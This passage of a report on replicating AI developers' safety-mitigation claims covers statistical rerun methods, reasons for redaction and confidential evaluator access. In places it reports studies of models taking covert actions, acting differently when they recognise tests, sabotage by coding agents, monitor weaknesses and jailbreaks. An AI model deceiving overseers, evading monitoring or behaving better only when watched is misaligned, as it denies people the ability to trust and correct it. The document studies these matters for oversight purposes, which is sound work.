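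CCDH's two results for GPT-4o are themselves ten points apart, at 53% in August and 43% in October. That is slightly more than the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the October test. The subjects were much the same, but the prompts, the number of repetitions or the model behind the name may have changed. (In slides for a CCDH presentation, Kaun (2026) gives 43% for the August test as well, which contradicts the report. Anyone planning a rerun needs to copy the figures from the original document.)

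Stamatis and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on 30 prompts written by CCDH, sending each one through the API 100 times. GPT-4o graded the answers and marked 20.3% as harmful, and 30.7% after a second message saying "This is for a presentation". Several of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes a competing mental health chatbot, so they had no commercial reason to make GPT-5 look safe.

Chance doesn't explain the gap between 20.3% and CCDH's 53%. Even if the 3,000 answers gave only as much information as 30 independent ones, the margin of error on the lower figure would be about 14 points. Grading is an obvious possible cause, since CCDH's researchers labelled answers by hand in August and Stamatis and colleagues used a model. The prompts and settings may also have differed. CCDH's researchers could find out how much of the gap comes from grading by labelling a sample of the new answers.

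In November 2026, CCDH published another test of ChatGPT with simulated children. It found that 41% of responses were harmful, rising to 82% when researchers used simple workarounds (Newsroom America, *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds*, 2026). The 53% from GPT-5 a year earlier falls between these figures, but neither comparison is good evidence of a trend, because the new test also covered protections for children, such as notifying parents, and may have used different prompts. To measure a change, CCDH would have to run the same prompts on both versions of ChatGPT, but the older version is no longer available.

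### Recovering a sample size from a published interval

Some developers publish an interval but leave out the number of prompts. An outsider can often work it out by running the formula backwards. Vishwarupe and colleagues, whose proposed checklist asks authors to report the uncertainty of every numerical safety claim, give a suitable example in an invented conference submission. In Vishwarupe and colleagues' example, training raises the refusal rate on a public set of harmful prompts from 71% to 94%, a difference of 23 points with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 26.7. (The example's wording has the training "reduce" refusals, a slip that could trip up anyone checking only the direction.)

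1. Half the width of the interval is 3.65 points. Dividing by 1.96 gives a standard error of 1.86 points, or 0.0186.
2. The two variance terms are 0.71 × 0.29 = 0.206 and 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.056, which add up to 0.262.
3. With equal numbers of prompts for each system, *n* = 0.262 / 0.0186², or about 760.

The figure of 760 assumes an unpaired analysis. A paired analysis would have given the same interval with about 510 prompts if the training had never turned a refusal into an answer.

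If a test set has only 200 prompts but the published interval implies a sample size of 760, the developer probably treated repeated answers to the same prompt as independent.

It also helps with planning. With totals alone, a rerun of the same size would have a margin of error of about 5.2 points on the gap between the two effects. A researcher who had set an agreement margin of 4 points could not conclude that the results agree, even if the two estimates were identical, and would do better to learn this before paying for the run.

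The formula can also estimate an interval for claims published without one. In OpenAI's automated mental health test, compliance rose from 27% to 92% on more than 1,000 conversations. If those conversations were unrelated, the 65-point difference has a margin of error of about 3 points, so a rerun on the same conversations with the same grader would have a fairly exact figure to match.

### Four verdicts

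Before comparing numbers, the researcher checks that both experiments used the same mitigated system, comparison model, test set, measure and grader, as listed in the claim's row.

| Verdict | Test |
|---|---|
| Tested a different question | At least one entry differs, and nobody has shown that the difference is too small to matter |
| Agrees | The entries match, and the whole 95% interval for the gap between the effects lies within the margin |
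| Disagrees | The entries match, and the whole interval lies outside the margin |
| Cannot tell | The interval crosses the edge of the margin, or the developer has published too little to compare the entries |

When compared with OpenAI's October claim, CCDH's test gets the first verdict, and would have no matter how many prompts it used. A deliberate replication also gets the first verdict, because its prompts are new.

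When the entries match, per-prompt results can show whether the rerun agrees with the published result. Suppose the developer in the phishing example releases its 400 grades. The researcher can then find every prompt whose grade changed in the rerun and apply the paired formula to the gap, where *b* is the number of prompts whose change shrank the effect and *c* is the number whose change enlarged it. The counts below are invented, and no prompt's grade changed for both systems.

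| Unsafe answers in the rerun | *b* and *c* | Gap in points (95% interval) | Verdict with an 8-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 and 14 | 15 and 10 | 2.5 (−2.4 to 7.4) | Agrees |
| 57 and 31 | 30 and 8 | 11 (5.2 to 16.8) | Cannot tell |
| 58 and 50 | 47 and 7 | 20 (13.4 to 26.6) | Disagrees |

With only the totals, the interval in the first row would run from −7.6 to 12.6, and the verdict would be "cannot tell" even if the rerun closely matched the original.

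In the middle row, the interval excludes zero, so the effect has almost certainly shrunk, but it is unclear whether it has shrunk by more than 8 points. Running each prompt several more times would narrow the interval, although the noise in the developer's single run would remain. The researcher can also compare each system with its own earlier result. The unmitigated model's 57 is close to the original 60, but the mitigated system went from 12 to 31, and chance alone would produce a change that large only about once in 500 reruns. The first things to check are therefore the mitigated system's version, system prompt and filters.

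## The reasons developers give for withholding materials

Under the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic may redact material from its periodic reports on catastrophic risk to meet legal obligations, protect intellectual property, keep the public safe or protect people's privacy. Its reasons "include but are not limited to" these four. Anthropic also promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to aim for a brief justification, though it expects many justifications to be "very high-level".

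A good reason for withholding one item may not apply to another. If a developer withholds its phishing prompts because they are too dangerous to publish, that doesn't explain why it also leaves out how many prompts there were or how often the unmitigated model refused them.

### Prompts and answers that could help someone cause harm

The case for secrecy is strongest for tests of chemical, biological and cyber abilities. In one test of GPT-5, OpenAI used long-form questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, from idea to release. It wrote the questions and rubrics with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in a national security setting. The questions and answers are hazardous, and the rubrics may be more dangerous than the questions, because a rubric detailed enough to grade such answers probably contains much of what an attacker would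 want to know. The grader was a version of o1-preview without its mitigations, which would also be hazardous to release.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives "public safety considerations" as the reason for most of its redactions. These include details of how the company vets users who get access without its classifiers, a whole section on its safeguards and an appendix. Another follows the claim, based on "limited testing", that most jailbreaks found so far make the model less capable, "sometimes substantially". Publishing a working jailbreak would be dangerous, but the number of jailbreaks tested and the average loss of capability on harmless tasks would be of little use to an attacker. Readers need both figures to judge the claim, and they can't tell whether the figures were redacted or never included.

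Both companies have published such figures for other sensitive tests. OpenAI had 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement try to plan violent attacks with GPT-5's reasoning model and with o3, without knowing which was which. They rated the GPT-5 model safer 65.1% of the time, with a 95% interval from 63.7% to 66.5%. An interval that narrow implies about 4,450 independent comparisons, but comparisons by 25 people are unlikely to be independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Readers can see this problem only because OpenAI published the interval and the number of testers. Anthropic reports that an AI supervisor watching for sabotage by its coding agents caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks in one test and 98% of 46 in another.

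Hazard is also a weaker argument against sharing materials under controlled conditions than against publishing them. In Anthropic's bug bounty programme, approved hackers sign a confidentiality agreement and receive eight harmful biological questions, which they try to get past the classifiers. An average of more than 100 hackers a month have taken part since May 2025. A researcher who wants to rerun a comparison could presumably see the questions on the same terms. However, these eight questions may be milder than those in the company's other tests, and a larger set would reveal more if it leaked.

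Developers sometimes withhold details of a mitigation because publishing them could help attackers get around it. OpenAI describes some of GPT-5's defences against prompt injection, then adds that "due to the adversarial nature of prompt injections, they are not all described here." This is reasonable, but it justifies withholding only how the defences work. A researcher can run the comparison without knowing that, as long as the developer identifies the version of the system and can switch the defences off for the unmitigated half.

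### Tests that leak into training data

The *Risk Report* also explains why developers worry about contamination. If Claude Opus 4.6 had trained on examples from its alignment tests, Anthropic writes, the results would probably be unreliable. Anthropic mainly guards against this by generating new scenarios for each run. It also uses some public test sets, which contain canary strings, unique pieces of text that let developers find the documents and exclude them from training. Preventing contamination therefore doesn't always require secrecy, though a canary string works only if developers look for it and nobody has copied the questions without it.

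A secret test can measure ability better than a public one, because a high score on public questions might reflect memory. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 350 "fully held-out" questions about laboratory work with viruses, from the nonprofits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Anthropic reports a score of 48.3% for Opus 4.6 on what is almost certainly the same test, because both companies give the same expert baseline of 22.1%. Since outside organisations supplied the test, readers can compare models from different companies, which they couldn't do with a secret test that only one company used.

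Contamination is a reason to withhold the questions and the answer key, but not the number of questions, which OpenAI gave. This reason stops applying once a developer retires a test. In August 2025, OpenAI said it would soon stop publishing results from its older standard test of disallowed content, which had become too easy. Releasing the prompts after that would do little harm to future measurements, and outsiders could use them to rerun old comparisons while the models remained available.

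Secrecy also doesn't stop the developer itself from optimising against a test. To make GPT-5 less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter and agree with users), OpenAI scored its answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of messages, GPT-5's main model then had an average sycophancy score of 0.052, 64% lower than GPT-4o's 0.145. OpenAI doesn't say whether it used the same grader for this test as in training. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones, which suggests the improvement was real, unless the training grader produced those figures too.

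Anthropic has also kept material out of training data for a different purpose. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's later risk report, the public version omits specific weaknesses in the monitoring of the company's AI agents, including simple ways to disable it. Anthropic wanted to keep these details out of search indexes and training data, presumably so that future models wouldn't learn how to avoid the monitoring. The blogger calls the omission reasonable but "a notable extra gap in transparency". The public version does disclose that the monitoring doesn't cover all use of agents, and that about 50 records a week go to researchers for manual review.

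### Conversations that came from users

Privacy is a strong reason to withhold real conversations. Removing names isn't always enough, because someone describing a crisis may give other details that identify them. But this reason applies only to what users wrote and any answers that repeat it, so a developer can still publish the number of conversations, their languages and the grader's instructions.

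In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI gives no reason for withholding the conversations or the grader's instructions for its Production Benchmarks, the family of tests behind its October 2025 results on distress. In the same card, it printed the exact grading prompts for one of its tests of factual accuracy. Privacy may be the reason for withholding the conversations, but that argument is much weaker if they are imitations. OpenAI calls them "conversations representative of production data", which could mean real conversations or imitations.

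Some users are willing to share their conversations. Anthropic studied an early release of Opus 4.6 using conversations that users had opted in to sharing with the company. Opting in to that isn't consent to publication, but a developer could ask for that consent too, as WildChat did.

### A comparison model that someone could steal or misuse

The *Risk Report* considers attackers who steal a model's weights to get a private copy without its strongest safeguards, or to make such a copy widely available. Anthropic believes its security would make theft difficult for most attackers, but does not extend this claim to state-backed attackers and sophisticated insiders. The risk of theft is a good reason not to publish a helpful-only model's weights or send copies to universities. It is a much weaker reason to refuse researchers API access, since the weights stay on the developer's servers.

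The researcher could still obtain dangerous answers. Anthropic already accepts some of that risk. Staff from the consultancy Deloitte spent three days testing both helpful-only and standard models for help with biological weapons, and participants in a separate trial used Claude with its safeguards removed. One life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions from the real-time classifiers, though the exempted version could serve as a baseline only for testing those classifiers. The danger therefore justifies vetting researchers and limiting what they can ask, but it doesn't justify refusing all of them, and it isn't a reason to withhold the baseline's refusal rate.

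### Trade secrets

Anthropic counts "technical details of our models and training methodologies" as intellectual property. Competitors would want these, but a rerun doesn't require them. A researcher who can send the same prompts to both systems can measure the difference without knowing how the developer trained either one. The training methods matter only to someone who wants to replicate the mitigation on another model. A grader may also be valuable, especially if it doubles as a reward model, but the researcher only needs to use it, not own it.

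The category also includes "other confidential business information", which could cover almost anything, including an embarrassing result. Readers can't check whether a company is using it to hide one, though an outside reviewer sometimes can. METR (2025) reviewed an unredacted draft of an earlier Anthropic risk report and found the redactions justified on balance.

### Expensive and unfinished tests

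Developers mostly cite cost as a reason for not rerunning a test. Anthropic reserves its expensive bioweapons trials for models below the frontier, where it needs a more thorough assessment to decide which protections apply. Participants get two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and some with Claude as well, and Deloitte grades the plans. The *Risk Report* uses the trial result for Claude Opus 4 and gives none for Opus 4.6. People with Claude scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points, against 25% for those without, or 2.53 times as high. Anthropic's threshold for stronger protections is 2.8 times, which would be a score of 70% in this trial and is within that margin.

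The company applied the stronger protections anyway, so little depended on the exact figure. But a result this uncertain is worth repeating, and few outsiders could afford to recruit the participants and pay the experts. Cost explains why nobody has done so. It doesn't explain withholding materials that already exist, such as each participant's score. (The plans and the rubric are another matter, because of the hazard.)

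OpenAI has suggested that its tests weren't ready to share. In August 2025, it wrote that it was still working to "mature" its evaluations of emotional dependency and distress so that it could "set and share reliable benchmarks". That was a fair reason at the time, but by late October the company was using tests on these subjects to support a public claim, and it still didn't release the conversations. If a test is good enough to support a claim, the version used for that claim is good enough to share, with a date and a warning that later versions may differ. When SecureBio's virology test changed from questions with one correct option to questions with several, OpenAI reported the change.

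### What the reasons leave uncovered

| Material | Reasons that can justify keeping it private |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Hazard, contamination, privacy |
| Answers | Hazard, privacy |
| Grader and rubric | Hazard if they contain dangerous answers, contamination, trade secrets |
| Unmitigated comparison model | Hazard, theft, trade secrets |
| Grades for each prompt, without the text | Rarely any |
| Number of prompts, refusal rates, number of attempts, margins of error | Rarely any |

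The last two rows have exceptions. For example, success rates broken down by type of weapon could show attackers where the filters are weakest. But an overall rate with its sample size would seldom help anyone do harm, and it's often missing.

Developers withhold some materials without explaining why. In the *Risk Report*, Anthropic lists five significant changes to its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, and the third entry reads only "[Redacted]". Readers learn that a safeguard changed, but not whether it became stronger or weaker. In a list of eight ways an attacker might get help from a model, the seventh is also redacted. Anthropic probably made both redactions for public safety, the reason it gives for others nearby.

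A redaction at least shows that something is missing. Anthropic's promise to disclose every redaction applies to its risk reports, but most mitigation comparisons appear in system cards, where a developer can omit a sample size without saying so. Outside researchers have to find these gaps themselves, for example by filling in the six entries for each figure.

### Three tiers of disclosure

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose letting authors withhold materials but limiting the claims they can base on them. Their rules would apply to papers submitted to NeurIPS that claim a frontier model is safe enough, falls below a danger threshold or has adequate mitigations. A model counts as frontier if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. The rules would also cover a paper about a smaller model if it reports any test of weapons assistance, autonomous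 cyberattacks, self-replication or strategic deception, whatever the result.

For each claim in their inventory, authors would write a scope statement with four parts:

1. The system they tested, for example a training snapshot, a version with relaxed refusals or the product as released.
2. The environment, such as an offline test or live use.
3. The components in place, including monitoring, scoring and human review.
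4. The remaining uncertainty, such as the grader's error rate or the chance that the model recognised the test.

A mitigation comparison would need one of these statements for each system. Vishwarupe and colleagues don't ask for that, so an author could satisfy the list while barely describing the baseline.

Authors would also assign each claim to a tier.

| Tier | When it applies | What authors provide | What the claim can support |
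|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release adds no material risk | Prompts, code, rubrics, data or substitutes, model versions and instructions for a rerun | Ordinary empirical conclusions |
| Controlled | Release would be risky, but confidential review is possible | Everything to a confidential panel or approved auditors, and a public summary with reasons for the redactions | Strong conclusions, with qualifications |
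| Restricted | Even confidential review isn't possible | The claim, the reasons for the restriction and why neither of the other tiers would work | Context only |

The proposal's most important rule is the one for the restricted tier. If nobody outside can check a claim, authors may still mention it, but they can't use it to argue that a model is below a threshold, that its mitigations are adequate or that the evidence supports release. If the phishing developer refused to show anyone its prompts or its unmitigated model, it could still report the fall from 30% to 6% as its own experience, but it would need other grounds for saying the model was safe to release.

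Reviewers would check the choice of tier, and the panel could move a claim from controlled to public if the materials turned out not to be sensitive. The panel's five to seven members would serve three-year terms, work in a secure environment without making local copies, and publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on whether the evidence was adequate. One reviewer would be enough for less sensitive materials. NeurIPS would start with the inventory and scope statements, add the panel in the second year for at most five papers per cycle, and introduce visible labels and penalties in the third.

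Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate this with the invented submission mentioned earlier, about training a model to refuse requests about weapons. Its main claim, in the controlled tier, is that the trained model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 private prompts. The rise in refusals on public prompts is in the public tier. The observation that incidents did not escalate during 90 days of monitoring is in the restricted tier, so it counts only as context. The imaginary panel accepts the main claim with three caveats: the grading model disagreed with human graders on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample, nobody tested the model as an agent, and nobody checked whether it recognised that it was being tested.

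The panel misses a larger problem. The paper's title credits refusal training with reducing the danger, but according to the scope statement, the authors relaxed the model's refusals and disabled its other safeguards before the private test. The test therefore can't show whether refusal training reduced the danger, and the main claim has no comparison model. The test may be sound evidence that the model lacks dangerous abilities. A real panel might well have caught this problem, but nothing on the proposed checklist would have prompted it to look.

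### The replies to objections

One objection is that some materials are too dangerous to release. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that a small, trusted group can examine them in confidence, as happens with medical data and classified research. This is their best reply, because outsiders can scrutinize materials without their being published, and developers already share hazardous materials with contractors and bug hunters.

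But the panel couldn't provide as much scrutiny as promised. The estimated workload is 40 to 60 hours per paper for the whole panel, or roughly 6 to 12 hours per member. That's enough to read the prompts, check the rubric and recount the grades, but probably too little to rerun a large test, even though the authors would have to supply access to the model. It's also unclear which tier the most dangerous tests belong in. Vishwarupe and colleagues include live tests of weapons assistance in the material that even a confidential panel can't see, but the main claim in their own example comes from a test on much the same subject.

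One objection is that strict rules would drive companies away from peer review, and another is that companies don't need NeurIPS to influence policy anyway. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit their most significant technical work because peer review gives it a legitimacy that corporate publication doesn't. This reply is weak. It may be true of new methods, but claims about particular products mostly appear elsewhere, as OpenAI's October claim did, and a company that disliked the rules could keep publishing that way without penalty.

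They also argue that if a company can't meet even the controlled tier's requirements, "that is information about the claim". Sometimes that's true, but the obstacle could also be a contract, an export law or the limit of five papers per cycle, none of which bears on whether the claim is true. The restricted-tier rule doesn't depend on this argument, because it applies whenever nobody has checked the claim, whatever the reason. Readers can apply the same rule to a system card without waiting for a conference to adopt it.

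The last objection is that companies could capture the panel, because few people are qualified to serve and many of them have ties to developers. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that the risk is real and propose fixed terms, access logs and a duty to step aside after recent collaboration or funding. These precautions are sensible, but the membership rules undermine them. The main text limits membership to unaffiliated academics and staff of national AI safety institutes. An appendix also allows staff of evaluation organisations if no single frontier developer supplies most of the organisation's funding, so an organisation funded entirely by three developers in equal shares would qualify.

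The panel is also supposed to work without knowing who wrote the paper. Its members therefore can't say whether they have a conflict of interest, so the organisation hosting the review would have to check. Anyone qualified to serve could probably identify a leading model within a few minutes of using it anyway. Dropping anonymity for this part of the review would be simpler and would make conflicts easier to catch.

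### Proof without access

Some researchers hope to avoid the choice between secrecy and scrutiny by developing cryptographic and statistical methods that would let a developer prove a specific claim about a system without revealing the system. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, argue that these methods can undermine the accountability they are meant to provide. Designers have to simplify a governance problem to turn it into a computation, and Paris and colleagues find that these designers share unexamined assumptions. They conclude that existing methods contain systematic fallacies, which dishonest developers could exploit while the public trusts the result. They want the field to become more interdisciplinary and to combine technical checks with non-technical ones.

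Remote attestation, in which secure hardware certifies which program and model ran, shows how this could happen. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies it to AI systems that help assess grant proposals and acknowledges its limits. Attestation can show that the approved model ran, but not that the model is good. If the rubric is flawed, attestation proves only that the system applied a flawed rubric consistently. It also depends on the chip manufacturer's keys, which a nation state might be able to forge.

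For the phishing test, attestation could prove that the two named systems answered 200 fixed prompts and that the named grader counted 60 unsafe answers from one and 12 from the other. Outsiders would then no longer have to trust the developer's report of what it ran. But a developer could still obtain a valid proof after choosing prompts that the unmitigated model was known to fail and using a lenient grader. Someone independent would have to read the prompts and a sample of the answers to discover this.

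## Rerunning a comparison under confidential access

A developer that keeps its prompts and unmitigated model private can still let a few outsiders use them under a confidentiality agreement. Whether they can rerun the comparison depends on what the agreement lets them use. Much of the outside testing that companies arrange has a different purpose. OpenAI, for example, describes open-ended work in which "outside teams apply their own methods" to early versions of a model. That work can produce a useful replication, but it doesn't check the developer's own figures.

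### What the evaluator needs

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside access into three levels. At Access Level 1 (AL1), evaluators send prompts to the model and read its answers. AL2 also lets them fine-tune the model, change how it picks each word and see the probabilities behind each choice. AL3 adds access to the model's internals, including its activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). Each level also gives evaluators more information about the model and the developer's own tests.

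The table compares these levels with what a rerun of a mitigation comparison requires.

| What the evaluator needs | Lowest level that includes it |
|---|---|
| The unmitigated model | AL1, as a helpful-only version or a training checkpoint |
| Filters the evaluator can switch on and off | AL1 |
| The system prompt | AL1 |
| Sampling settings | AL2 |
| The software around an agent | AL3, as a description of its design |
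| The test set | AL3, in part, as adversarial prompts from safety datasets |
| Logs of the developer's original run | AL3, as full transcripts |
| The grader and its rubric | None |
| Enough computing time | None |
| The right to publish a disagreement | None |

A rerun therefore needs only the lowest level of access to the model, but it needs the most detailed information about the test. Someone repeating the invented phishing comparison only has to send the same 200 prompts to both versions and has no reason to look at activations. This should make developers more willing to accept a rerun. Charnock and colleagues associate the worst security risks with AL3, where an evaluator might reconstruct parts of the model, and they note that even the word probabilities available at AL2 can reveal the model's size and architecture.

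Charnock and colleagues designed the levels for tests of dangerous abilities, in which evaluators usually bring their own questions and scoring, which probably explains why the levels leave out the grader. An evaluator with full AL1 access could therefore have both versions of the phishing model and still know almost nothing about how the developer got 60 and 12. At that level, the developer may give only a yes-or-no assurance about its internal tests. OpenAI once gave METR this kind of assurance, saying that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Charnock and colleagues let companies mix levels, so a developer could combine AL1 access to the model with AL3 information about one test, and also provide the grader.

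Time is often short as well. All three levels assume at least 20 business days, the period described as appropriate for most model evaluations in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't build new tests or repeat failed ones. A rerun needs less preparation because the test already exists, but human grading and agent tasks are slow.

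Limits on the number of requests can be just as restrictive. For example, Chouldechova and colleagues used about 240,000 answers per model in their experiment on sampling settings. An evaluator with an ordinary customer's quota might never finish such a run.

The evaluator also has to keep the developer's secrets. METR (2026) gives each unreleased model a codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers on that evaluation can see the model's answers. METR's test agents are public, but it keeps the code for each evaluation in a secret copy. This secrecy protects the developer but may prevent a third party from repeating METR's work. Developers have some reason to worry about leaks. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen an API key for public models and later probed its public infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

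### Reviewing a result without rerunning it

METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026, mostly by reading and asking questions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), Anthropic provided the unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6, a draft of its internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also used its own measurements of the model's abilities, but it did not try to repeat Anthropic's experiments.

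Through confidential access, METR learned things that no rerun would have shown. Anthropic had scanned the model's training environments for tasks that might reward seeking power. METR at first considered the published information about this scan a significant problem. Anthropic then privately shared more of the results, including that the scan had failed on 4% of environments and that people had done a basic check of those, and METR downgraded the problem to minor.

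The same correspondence shows the weakness of a review. Anthropic had reported a score on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It told METR privately that the experiments had methodological issues and that Opus 4.6 probably performs worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability and slightly more inclined to expect uncaught problems in Anthropic's other experiments. METR knew about the fault because Anthropic mentioned it. An evaluator running the test might have found it independently, although a rerun with the same faulty code might have returned the same score.

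METR publicly disagreed with part of Anthropic's assessment, as it was free to do. It accepted the overall conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". But it rated itself uncertain about one of the four main supporting claims, that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR also reviewed the five redactions, four labeled as intellectual property and one as public safety. It thought that publishing any of them would disadvantage Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, though Anthropic could release some of the information in one passage with little disadvantage.

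For a later review of Anthropic's section on automated research, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report, with an appendix on the differences. This approach would suit a disputed rerun because readers can see what the reviewer thought before the developer responded.

In November 2026, METR came closer to checking a developer's figure. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October to estimate how much faster the company's models were improving than before. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. Using Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, METR got 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and explained that its figure was higher because it included unreleased models. METR wasn't evaluating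 a mitigation, and its work wasn't strictly a rerun because it used different data, but it shows that an outsider can recalculate a developer's figure from confidential records.

The public can't repeat the calculation because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers speed up. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this "makes it harder for others to check METR's work", in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Readers have to trust both METR and Anthropic's data, which is better than relying on Anthropic alone because METR sells no models.

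Redactions weaken a report less when the evaluator says how much they matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. A rerun could include a similar statement covering the prompts, settings and results for each system.

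### Apollo Research and OpenAI, before and after training

In 2025, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, listed in Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, examined whether training could stop models from taking covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. OpenAI trained versions of its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to consider written principles against such behaviour before acting. Apollo, an outside group, worked with OpenAI to test the models before and after this training, using 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments that differed from those used in the training.

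| Model | Covert actions before | Covert actions after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 12.6 points |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 8.4 points |

Each covert-action rate fell by about 97%, or roughly 30-fold. Rounding alone would allow anything from about 28-fold to 39-fold for o3. Grading errors could matter even more, since a false-alarm rate of 0.3% would account for most of the covert actions recorded after training.

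A more serious doubt concerns what caused the fall in covert actions. The models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, and the study found that this made them less likely to act covertly. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

The starting versions of o3 and o4-mini had already been through OpenAI's normal training, so the comparison measures what the new training added and provides little evidence about a model with no mitigations. It is also an original experiment by two partners, rather than one partner's check of a figure the other had published. To rerun it, a third organisation would need both versions of each model, the environments and the grader. The ordinary versions of o3 and o4-mini were public products, but OpenAI did not release the specially trained ones, so the public could repeat at most the "before" half of the comparison.

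### Who has access now, and who controls publication

Government institutes were among the first outsiders to get the materials for a comparison. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) several versions of safety classifiers, along with classifier scores, details of how the safeguards work and lists of known weaknesses. With several versions of a classifier, an institute can measure what each one adds.

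So far, though, the published examples are mostly about finding faults. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that at first seemed useless to attackers. CAISI then combined them with an attack on the AI agent itself, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. This finding helped OpenAI fix its product, but it doesn't show how much any safeguard reduced the success rate.

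In October 2026, Anthropic set out its terms for private evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment staff. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* lists three exclusions: customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic is willing to share architectural details in some cases after internal approval. Anthropic withholds them by default because evaluators may also work for other companies. These exclusions would not normally prevent a rerun.

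OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with the research labs Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on the evaluation: model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and discussions with staff. The scope and terms differ widely.

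| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No veto. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can dispute them publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
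| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | No public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internals during training | Some findings published, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Of the six, METR's position at Anthropic looks the most suitable for a rerun. METR has access close to an employee's, which should include helpful-only models, test sets, graders and logs, and it can publish a disagreement. But its job is to assess risk, and the announced terms don't commit it to repeating a particular comparison. At OpenAI, Transluce has the most relevant task. It receives models, alignment tests, results and computing resources, so it could probably rerun one of those tests. Its first assessment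 lasts only six weeks, with a follow-on of about eight weeks intended for early 2027.

Apollo's six-person team has four months at OpenAI. Its materials include training checkpoints and records of training interventions, which could support another before-and-after comparison. However, the four claims the team will assess are about whether training encouraged subversion, whether tests or internal use revealed any, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. None is about whether a mitigation reduced the rate of a behavior.

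The companies and evaluators argued over publication rights before agreeing to these terms. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report, says both developers were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October, according to people familiar with the talks. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over whole reports. Anthropic still reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators.

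Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Depending on how "confidential" is defined, such a contract could prevent an evaluator from reporting a failed rerun. If an evaluator repeats the phishing test and finds 31 unsafe answers from the mitigated system instead of 12, the new count might qualify as confidential because it is unpublished information about the developer's model. A contract for a rerun therefore needs to exempt the counts, the margin of error and the verdict from confidentiality from the start, while the prompts and answers can remain secret.

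Delaying publication can also make a disagreement with the developer's results less useful. OpenAI can ask its assessors to postpone publication, and developers replace models quickly. Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 after about three months. A developer could reasonably ask for a few weeks to fix a dangerous fault, but with a much longer delay, the assessors' result might appear after most users have moved to another model.

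### The criticism of OpenAI's arrangement

In September, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Critics say the November terms fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

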